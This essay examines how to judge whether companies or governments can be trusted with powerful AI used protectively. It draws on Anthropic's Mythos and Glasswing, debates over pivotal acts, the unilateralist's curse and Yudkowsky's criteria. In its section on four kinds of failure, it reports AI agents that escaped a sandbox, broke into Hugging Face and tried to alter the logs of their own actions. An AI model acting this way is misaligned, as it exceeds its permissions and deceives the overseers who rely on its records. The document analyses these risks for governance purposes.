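# Judging which actors could be trusted to use powerful AI protectively

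## What it means to trust an actor with protective AI

Using AI protectively means using it to prevent or limit a catastrophe. An AI system might find software flaws so that engineers can fix them before attackers exploit them, detect an engineered pathogen early, or help stop a project that is about to release a dangerous AI. A system that can do this work well could also do great harm, so it matters who controls it. The "actor" that controls it could be a company, a government, or a consortium of either.

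Deciding whether to trust an actor with protective AI is partly an old problem, which auditors, regulators and voters face with every powerful institution. But AI may give an actor more power than any of these groups could later take back.

### A protective task and the power behind it

Software security is the plainest example. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search critical software for security flaws (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also searches open-source code itself. The model proposes candidate flaws, a person checks whether each one is real, and Anthropic reports the real ones to the program's maintainers, who write a fix. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) described findings from 25 projects, some of which led to fixes in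 OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. By October, six months of scanning had turned up over 29,000 candidates, of which people had managed to review about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Defenders and attackers both start by finding weaknesses. Whoever holds a list of thousands of unrepaired ones can use it to schedule repairs or to carry out attacks.

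Scanning code is a modest task, and if one company did it badly, another could take over. Protective tasks get larger, up to the much-disputed "pivotal act", a single action that would move the world from a dangerous course to a much safer one. Somewhere in that range, the task requires a decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to settle an outcome that others could not then reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the ways that believers in such an advantage think it could be gained, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the extreme case a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would leave rivals subject to one state's will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company might turn a temporary lead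 into permanent dominance without weapons, by securing semiconductor materials before others saw their importance, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or shaping regulation in its own favor.

There are fair reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against rivals only slightly behind, which is where rivals usually are. Nations that expect to fall behind might also resort to sabotage, or even missile strikes, before the leader could use its lead.

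### How a fast takeoff changes the choice

The value of a small lead depends on how fast AI improves. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or less. In the usual account of how this could happen, AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, reduces much of the question of whether progress would accelerate to one number, r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research and r is below 1, progress slows because new advances get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Progress holds steady if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. The paper relies on central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields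 of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Those estimates rest on limited data, and something else might well prevent an explosion driven by software alone. The existing evidence suggests that such an explosion could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

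A lead of a given length is worth more when AI progress is faster. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster, a follower who stayed four calendar months behind would lack advances that take forty months at today's pace.

A mistake about the holder would then be very hard to correct. Replacing a bad holder takes an election, a lawsuit, a boardroom fight or a new statute, and all of these move at human speed. Chan and colleagues add that ordinary checks on power, such as governments restraining each other or courts restraining a president, depend on nobody being far smarter and more capable than everyone else. They allow that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does in general. That would leave more time, but it would be rash to plan on it.

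In late 2026 a few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest AI systems, and their public products are less capable than what they have internally. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their own staff doubt these models can be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician used one such research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson correctly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the question of whether to trust a company arises well before it launches a product.

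### Four ways that trust can fail

An actor with protective AI can lose control of it, let someone steal it, abuse it, or fail to use it in time.

Loss of control is a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. The best-known case so far is the Hugging Face incident of 2026. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data) to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own behavior. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm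 could take over the whole internet. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the essay also reports similar, less severe incidents there.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for any of this, so examining the company's motives would not have helped predict it. The useful evidence is technical: how the AI behaves under test, whether its overseers can follow what it is doing, and how soon they notice problems.

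Even an actor with good intentions could have its model stolen. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Karnofsky warns in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* that an incautious actor could get the weights of a powerful but unaligned model and then run it without much further effort. An assessor's findings about the original holder's character would then be worthless, because someone nobody had assessed would also have the model. Evidence about the actor's security helps, such as whether skilled intruders hired to test it can get in and how many employees could leave with a copy of the weights.

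Abuse can happen even when alignment and security both succeed, because the AI does what its holder intends and the holder may intend harm. Good alignment makes this worse in one respect. Would-be tyrants have long needed other people to go along with them, and a system that reliably follows orders reduces that need. Chan and colleagues note that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation it takes to seize power, and that actors with secret access to the best systems could aim persuasion at particular decision-makers. Laboratory tests of the model will not reveal such a plan, so an assessor has to look at who can give the AI orders, who can refuse or report them, and how these people behaved when they last had unchecked power.

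Even a competent, secure and decent actor can fail to protect anyone if its help comes too late. Project Glasswing shows on a small scale how this can happen. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 repaired flaws seven months into the project. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings at the start of November, so about 0.6% had been repaired. Nearly 12,000 of those findings had been added since early September, and only 15 more flaws had been repaired in that time. As Cornelißen points out, the ledger covers only open-source software, and partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repair their own products without announcing it. The count is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, but it shows fairly clearly that in open-source software the AI finds flaws much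 faster than people can check and fix them.

So evidence of timeliness has to cover every step, including those taken by people outside the actor who must install the patch or give the vaccine. It also needs careful reading, because Karnofsky warns that an actor may be biased toward thinking the world is better off if it acts first. Eagerness to step in would look good on a test of readiness, but one would also expect it from an actor about to overreach.

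An actor's strength on one of these counts is little evidence of strength on the others. Secrecy might help a military program keep its model weights very secure while also preventing outsiders from seeing how it uses them.

### The organization and the model

People can easily confuse trust in an organization with trust in an AI system. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from staff vetting to AI, takes four dimensions by which people judge other people (benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency) and argues that they also apply to businesses and AI systems. It finds that the last three carry over to AI reasonably well. Benign intentions are less clear-cut. One can at least ask what an organization's leaders want and what its rules reward, but talk of a model's intentions may describe its design, its instructions, or behavior that nobody deliberately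 gave it.

Trusting an actor is different from trusting its AI model, because a careful company can build a model that misbehaves and a bad government can use a well-behaved one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) observes that responsible processes inside an organization do not show that the resulting systems are trustworthy. Likewise, a favorable evaluation of a model applies only to that model, and does not establish who will give it orders next year or what the company will build next. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured the two kinds of trust separately, asking about things like chatbots and robots for trust in AI technology, and asking, among other things, whether the creators of AI put safety over profits for trust in AI companies.

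### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Surveys of this kind measure an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude toward people we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property of those people. The philosopher Onora O'Neill bases an argument on this distinction in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Finding out who deserves trust is far harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents have distrusted a measles vaccine that would have protected their children.

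The same caution applies to AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust has some political importance, but it does not settle whether any given company is reliable. O'Neill recommends asking more narrowly whether a particular claim is true, whether a particular institution will keep a particular commitment, and what evidence there is of its honesty, reliability, competence and motivation.

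### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, provides the most useful division of trustworthiness. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

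That last condition matters a great deal for AI. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when an outside power would punish deceit. Much of the good conduct of companies and governments may be cooperation of this sort, maintained by pressure from courts, rivals and the press. A decisive AI capability could remove that outside power, leaving only trust in the strict sense. Years of good behavior under supervision are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of how an actor would behave with such a capability.

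Mayer and colleagues then name three qualities that make a party worth trusting:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets a party have influence in a specific domain. It does not transfer automatically. A company that trains excellent models may be poor at keeping out spies.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the one who trusts it, apart from any profit motive. It has a direction, which causes trouble when an AI system affects everyone. A government may be devoted to its own citizens and indifferent to everybody else.
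- **Integrity** means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough: a firm that faithfully pursued profit at all costs would fail the test unless one approved of that principle.

Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of goodwill. Most outsiders are in roughly that position toward AI developers. They can compare a developer's statements with its actions, but they have seldom seen how it treats them when helping them requires a sacrifice that nobody is forcing it to make.

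The model is limited because it was designed for one person's trust in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think trust in institutions makes sense only if it shares important features with trust between people. Martin and Mercer apply a nearly identical list to businesses, which suggests that it does. But an organization can change its leaders or owners quickly, so a finding that it is benevolent may only describe three or four people who could leave.

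Preventing each of the four failures takes a different mix of the three qualities. Preventing theft depends almost entirely on ability. Keeping control of an AI takes ability, and also integrity if the actor has promised to stop at some danger sign and that sign appears. Acting in time takes ability and enough benevolence to make the necessary sacrifices. Avoiding abuse depends on benevolence and integrity, and more ability makes abuse worse, so an assessor who averaged the scores for the three qualities could prefer the more dangerous actor.

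## Deciding what the actor would do and whether it should act alone

An assessor should first name the protective act, because an actor fit for one act may be unfit for another. "Using AI protectively" could mean repairing a web browser at its maker's request or destroying a rival's data center. The more force an act involves, the less anyone else can do if the actor is wrong, so the actor must meet a higher standard.

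### A scale of protective acts

This scale runs from the gentlest acts to the most forceful.

| Protective act | Whose agreement the actor needs | What happens if the actor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws | The software's maintainers | Maintainers reject or reverse the fix |
| Detecting threats, such as pathogens or break-ins | Whoever controls the data or the site | False alarms, missed threats, misuse of private data |
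| Monitoring other AI projects by consent | Each project | Trade secrets leak, or a dangerous project passes inspection |
| Stopping other AI projects by force | Nobody's | Damage that may be permanent, and possibly retaliation |

Fixing software flaws mostly takes ability. The actor has to find real flaws, keep the list of unrepaired ones away from attackers, and report them in a form maintainers can use. Its motives matter less than usual, because maintainers see every proposed fix and can reject it, but its security matters as much as ever.

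An actor that detects threats handles other people's data, such as medical records or network traffic, so it needs the integrity to use that data for nothing else. Its alarms must also be accurate, and the accuracy required depends on what an alarm triggers. Commenters on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) discussed a hypothetical system that would scan internet traffic for rogue AI and shut down the computers running it. The system would shut down nearly everything if it were too sensitive and miss the rogue AI if it weren't sensitive enough. A precise system would probably need constant updates, each of which would give a hostile AI another chance to tamper with it. One commenter, an engineer, wanted a person to review every alarm, because an attacker who could fake one might choose the target of the response. A misdirected email would be a nuisance, but a misdirected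 missile would be a disaster. An actor may therefore be trustworthy enough to run a detector but far from trustworthy enough to connect it to a weapon.

An actor that monitors other AI projects with their consent must also be impartial. Its inspectors would see how those projects build powerful AI, so a developer that inspected its competitors would have a conflict of interest. It should at least accept the same inspections. Projects can withdraw, which gives the monitor a reason to behave well, but the most dangerous project can also refuse to be inspected.

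Stopping other projects by force removes that freedom. Critch's examples include hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck AI hardware, and demonstrating a powerful weapon and then making threats. An actor that does this has to be right about how dangerous its target is, whether its own AI is aligned and how everyone watching will react, and it may not get a second attempt. A government can also use the law to force a company to stop, but courts and elections can reverse that decision.

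### Who gets access to Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models is the best-documented case at the low end of the scale. Anthropic announced the first of them, Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared an increase in large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

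Anthropic invited the members and described them as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on, which is also true of many organizations it did not invite. It gave a more specific criterion when it added about 150 organizations in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners worked in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements first.

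Since October, security teams have been able to apply. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access, and the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the conditions:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
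| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 |

The conditions get stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm a few basic controls, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff, restrict outgoing network traffic and prove their expertise, for instance with professional certifications or a redacted test report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organization together, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

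These criteria mostly test identity, competence and security. Apart from a ban on requests with stated malicious intent, they do little to test whether an applicant means well. That gap matters less because Anthropic keeps customers' data by default to look for misuse and can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Nobody could supervise the holder of a decisive capability in that way, so the same criteria would be far too weak for judging Anthropic itself.

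Anthropic has also found ways to help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model toward an attack, but one who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Mythos therefore runs in the background of some security products, whose customers see only the results. For any protective act, an assessor can similarly ask how much of the capability the actor needs to hold.

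The program has found over 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). But Anthropic (2026) conceded, when announcing a broader cybersecurity effort on October 8, that it had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

### Who objected

Some people thought Anthropic had admitted too few organizations. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have such technology to avoid distorting competition. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that in early May, European finance ministers wanted access for their banks.

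The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The June expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others.

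A third group objected to Anthropic making the choice at all. In *The Mythos Question*, Schneier and Lie (2026) argued against private companies having unilateral control over AI that affects security and safety. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that although Anthropic chose to hold the model back, no government could have stopped the company from releasing it.

That changed on June 12, when the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with more safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said that the government's letter gave no details and that the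 bypass it had seen turned up only minor, already known flaws. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

This is about the closest real example so far of one actor forcibly stopping another's AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the state could now switch off a deployed system without publicly giving reasons, and noted that two Chinese companies released comparable models for anyone to use at around the same time. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that governments could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies,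 and that countries relying on American AI could lose it whenever the United States chose. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as the decision follows a fair and transparent process set by law.

The order cut off everyone, including defenders, but it lasted only 18 days. The company and the government could still negotiate, and the models could be switched back on. A strike that destroyed a rival's hardware could not be reversed in this way.

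### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote some of the best-known advice for a cautious actor in 2022. He used the term "deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI, when nobody is sure how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022) he suggested that cautious actors should:

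- put a lot of work into alignment;
- assess how dangerous AI is, and demonstrate the danger to others;
- avoid races, which make caution harder;
- share information selectively, so that safety methods spread widely but the code for a dangerous system does not;
- work toward worldwide monitoring, led by states, that can find and stop incautious projects;
- deploy AI defensively, which means waiting until a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then using it urgently against the dangers from less cautious developers' AI.

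Project Glasswing is a modest example of defensive deployment. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards. Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders a head start that would last only until another developer released an equivalent model.

Parts of the list are in tension. To deploy AI defensively, a developer needs a better system than incautious developers have, and trying to stay ahead of them is hard to distinguish from racing. Any company at the frontier can describe its position as defensive. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, one of these companies, in 2025, so his later views on whether such companies deserve trust are an insider's. But he gave the monitoring role to states, and nothing in the list calls for a company to stop its rivals by force.

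### The case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that gentler measures can work. He argues that even if a careful developer builds and aligns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, other developers will not be far behind. Unless someone stops them within months, he expects a less careful one to eventually build an AGI that destroys the world.

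Yudkowsky thinks persuasion would not stop other AGI developers in time. He says an AI that explained the risks to the public would be "cool", but some company or open-source group would destroy the world anyway. He argues that preventing every other AGI takes a great deal of power, so weakness cannot be what makes an AI that does this safe. His example of such an act, in passages that Critch quotes, is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He later explained that he chose such a blunt example to be frank about how frightening these acts are.

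Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, would rather look for pivotal acts that are less destructive and easier to align an AI to perform, but he too expects that something fairly local and discrete will be necessary. In his reply to Critch, he distinguishes between being "safer" in the sense of being less likely to cause harm oneself and in the sense of making harm less likely overall. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, an AI project that renounces drastic action becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the world may become more likely to suffer one.

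The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the careful developer's lead is short and that nobody else will restrain the developers behind it. The best closed models lead open ones by an estimated four months, which supports the first assumption. Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on the second. The US government suspended Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request, so outsiders are more willing to intervene than you would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But the government restrained only American companies, while Chinese developers kept releasing models.

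### Critch's objections

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one careful developer's success would not protect the world if unsafe projects carried on. But he denies that the careful developer should therefore plan to shut those projects down by itself.

His first reason is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory intends to burn the world's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they will rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory would also have to hire people who were willing to attack other companies and violate national borders. Critch points out that an executive who employs such people has to worry that one of them will steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company for the sake of some greater good. Once the laboratory had a powerful system, its staff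 would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

Critch also sees a gap in the logic. A developer is likely to produce other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. These outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

Mythos was a partial test of this idea. Anthropic demonstrated an alarming capability, and within weeks central bankers, finance ministers and the White House were arguing over who should have it. Critch was right that evidence can move outsiders, but it moved them toward a sudden order with no published reasons rather than the careful regulation he had in mind.

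Critch supports developing tools that could disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning to build these tools themselves, because a developer would be trusting its own AI to carry out or advise on an attack, and that AI might be deceiving the developer. So even if the world needs a way to shut down dangerous AI, that need isn't a reason for the particular company being assessed to have it.

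### A pivotal process instead of a pivotal act

As an alternative, Critch proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions together bring about the change that a pivotal act would have imposed. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any infrastructure that seemed to be running rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution did it all without asking anyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed and manufactured the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch thinks a process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because no single group would alarm everyone else. He admits the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that it would succeed.

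Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would have to monitor the world's computers, decide when to fire the emitters and deal with countries that refused to take part. This is a fair criticism of the example. Even if many institutions shared the work, the act would still be forced on any country that had not agreed to it, and an assessor should still place it at the top of the scale.

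Bensinger objects because he expects safety-conscious projects to already be slower than careless ones, and he worries that extra steps and participants would lead to design by committee. In his view, any unnecessary delay once a project is building and deploying AGI "seems like suicide". He also worries that a plan with many layers makes it harder to see which part is supposed to save the world, and therefore harder to notice if the plan would fail.

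Another commenter attributed much of the disagreement to differing assumptions about how continuous AI progress will be, and complained that talk of pivotal acts leads people to overlook gradual measures, such as one that would persuade a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. That measure would reach about two-thirds of developers within five years if progress is steady, but would have barely started in a fast takeoff. Someone who favors a gradual process therefore needs to say how long it would take, and someone who favors a pivotal act needs to show that there is no time for anything else.

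### The unilateralist's curse

Another reason for caution about acting alone is that one actor's judgment can decide the matter for everyone, even when all the actors are competent and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. In one of its examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

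Suppose five actors could each shut down a foreign AI project by force, and that doing so would in fact be harmful. Each studies the case honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would be good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so there is a 41% chance that at least one acts. With n actors who each have an error rate of p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten equally careful actors, it rises to 65%.

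An assessor who examined these actors one at a time might approve all five, since each is right nine times out of ten. But the actor that goes ahead is the one that has overestimated the benefits most, and it will probably be sincere and confident.

Requiring agreement makes a harmful act less likely, but it can also block a beneficial one. The next table shows the same five actors, assuming each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial act.

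| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone. Bensinger's fears about committees apply well to a unanimity rule but less to a majority vote, which avoids both problems fairly well if it can be held in time.

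The 10% figure is illustrative, and real errors are rarely independent. If all five actors relied on the same intelligence report, and it had a 10% chance of misleading them all, a majority vote would approve the harmful act 10% of the time, as often as a single actor would. A consortium whose members all depend on the leading developer for their evidence therefore provides much less protection than its size suggests.

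Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should give weight to the judgment of others who could also act, even if it still believes it is right. An assessor can check whether the actor has asked others who have the same information and could do the same thing, and what they said. If they considered acting and declined, that is evidence against the act, and an actor that never asked needs a good explanation.

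Lack of time might be a reason to act alone, but actors can do much of the deliberation in advance. They can agree on what would count as an emergency, who would have to confirm it and how many votes would be enough, so that only the vote remains when the emergency comes. Fixing software flaws needs no such agreement, because a maintainer can undo a bad patch the next day. But if an actor proposed to stop another project by force and refused to make any such agreement while there was still time, the assessor would have a strong reason to turn it down.

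## Choosing the criteria and setting the bar

An assessor who knows what an actor would do with protective AI still has to decide which qualities to look for and how much of each is enough. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave the fullest early list of these qualities. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, but his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with, so Rob Bensinger eventually proposed releasing the draft with few changes.

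### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky graded projects on each dimension, from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent". A project with token security, for example, keeps strangers from wandering through the building, but the adequate levels are much more demanding.

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in the command structure, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would let technical leaders keep a way to erase the disks, in case it suddenly decided to publish the AI. |
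| Research closure | Code, designs and ideas that would help others build AGI stay inside the project. |
| Strong operational security | Even a major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass vetting like that for a security clearance, and the AI runs in a guarded room with no outside network connection. |
| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff commit to preserving human values and rights in the long run. In the short run they put not harming humanity ahead of their own bright ideas. |
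| Alignment mindset | The project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it. A technical lead who has invented new alignment methods has the authority to see the job through. |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else. |

The standards are this high because Yudkowsky had a pivotal act in mind. In a comment on the list, Bensinger quoted a strategy summary that MIRI had shared the same year. It described a project that would build an AI with only the minimum capability needed for that act, and whose developers would have to be able to explain what every part of the system was doing. MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions. A company that only wants to fix flaws in web browsers could fail to meet most of these conditions and still be useful.

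Yudkowsky also claimed that when two projects merge, the result tends to be only as good as the weaker one. This is plausible for security, because a thief needs only one way in, and for leadership, because a reckless director who keeps a vote can still influence decisions. Resources are an exception, since two companies can pool their chips and researchers. A merger might therefore give a project the lead it needs while weakening the qualities that made it safe for that project to lead. This is a reason for caution about promises like OpenAI's in 2018 to assist a safer project that came close to AGI first.

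### Six properties and the failures they prevent

Yudkowsky wrote for people who might build or join such a project. An outsider needs a slightly different list that gives more weight to what outsiders can observe.

| Property | What an assessor asks | Failure it mainly helps prevent | Closest item on the 2017 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment competence | Can the actor make its AI do what it intends, and notice when the AI does something else? | Loss of control | Alignment mindset |
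| Security | Can the actor keep the model weights from thieves? | Theft | Operational security, and part of research closure |
| Internal governance | Who can give the AI orders, and who can refuse them? | Abuse | Trustworthy command |
| Accountability | Who outside the actor can demand answers, stop it or punish it? | Abuse, and carelessness of every kind | None |
| Track record | What did the actor do when keeping its word was expensive? | All four | None |
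| Stated intentions | What has the actor promised to do, and never to do? | Abuse, and acting too late | Common good commitment |

Trustworthy command and internal governance only partly overlap as criteria. Yudkowsky mostly wanted to know whether the people in charge understood the danger of unaligned AI. That understanding protects against foolish orders, but a chief executive may understand alignment perfectly and still want to rule the world, so an assessor also needs to know whether anyone could refuse that executive's orders.

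The six properties do not include resources because resources show what an actor can do, not whether it deserves trust. Resources still affect the decision, because entrusting an actor with too few chips or engineers is less likely to achieve anything. Such an actor is likely to fail in the fourth way, by helping too late.

Track record and stated intentions are both largely evidence of what an actor will want to do once it has the power, so counting them separately would give motives double weight. The calculations below therefore treat them as one criterion, good motives, alongside four others: alignment competence, security, internal governance and accountability.

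### The missing criterion: accountability

The most serious omission from the 2017 list is accountability to outsiders. When the list mentions outside authorities at all, it is mostly as a hazard. For example, at the "excellent" level of trustworthy command, Yudkowsky imagined that no local authority could step in and undo the project's safety measures.

His reason was that a board or government that did not understand alignment might order a disastrous release, which technical staff could prevent by erasing the disks. But staff who can defy their own board are answerable to nobody, and understanding alignment does not guarantee that they have good motives. The arrangement is tolerable only because erasing a model is so much less dangerous than using it. An assessor can therefore accept a few unaccountable people having the power to block a model's use far more readily than having the power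 to direct it.

Closed research also makes accountability harder, because outsiders cannot check it. *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the example of a company that could train a model to serve the company's interests covertly, then sell it to governments and armies. Such a secret loyalty would be much harder to hide if the company had to publish how it trained the model. The author, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concedes that full transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China, and expects a more limited system built on outside auditors.

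AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, goes further. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan calls for a verified deal between the United States and China. Designs, training methods and alignment techniques from the data centers that train the most advanced models would be published, and companies in several countries would reach comparable capability. The plan would therefore create many open projects with no overwhelming lead, rather than the one closed project with a long lead that Yudkowsky wanted.

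Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone restrains the least careful developers. If nobody does, publishing a shortcut to AGI helps them, and Yudkowsky's case for secrecy holds. Under an enforced deal, secrecy mainly protects the actor from scrutiny. For now, an assessor should give credit for keeping weights and dangerous methods from the public, but not for keeping them from auditors who have agreed to confidentiality.

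### Nobody has a two-year lead

MIRI wanted a project far enough ahead that it could spend substantial time on safety measures before someone less careful caught up. On Yudkowsky's scale, a lead of about one year over most of the field counted only as "improving".

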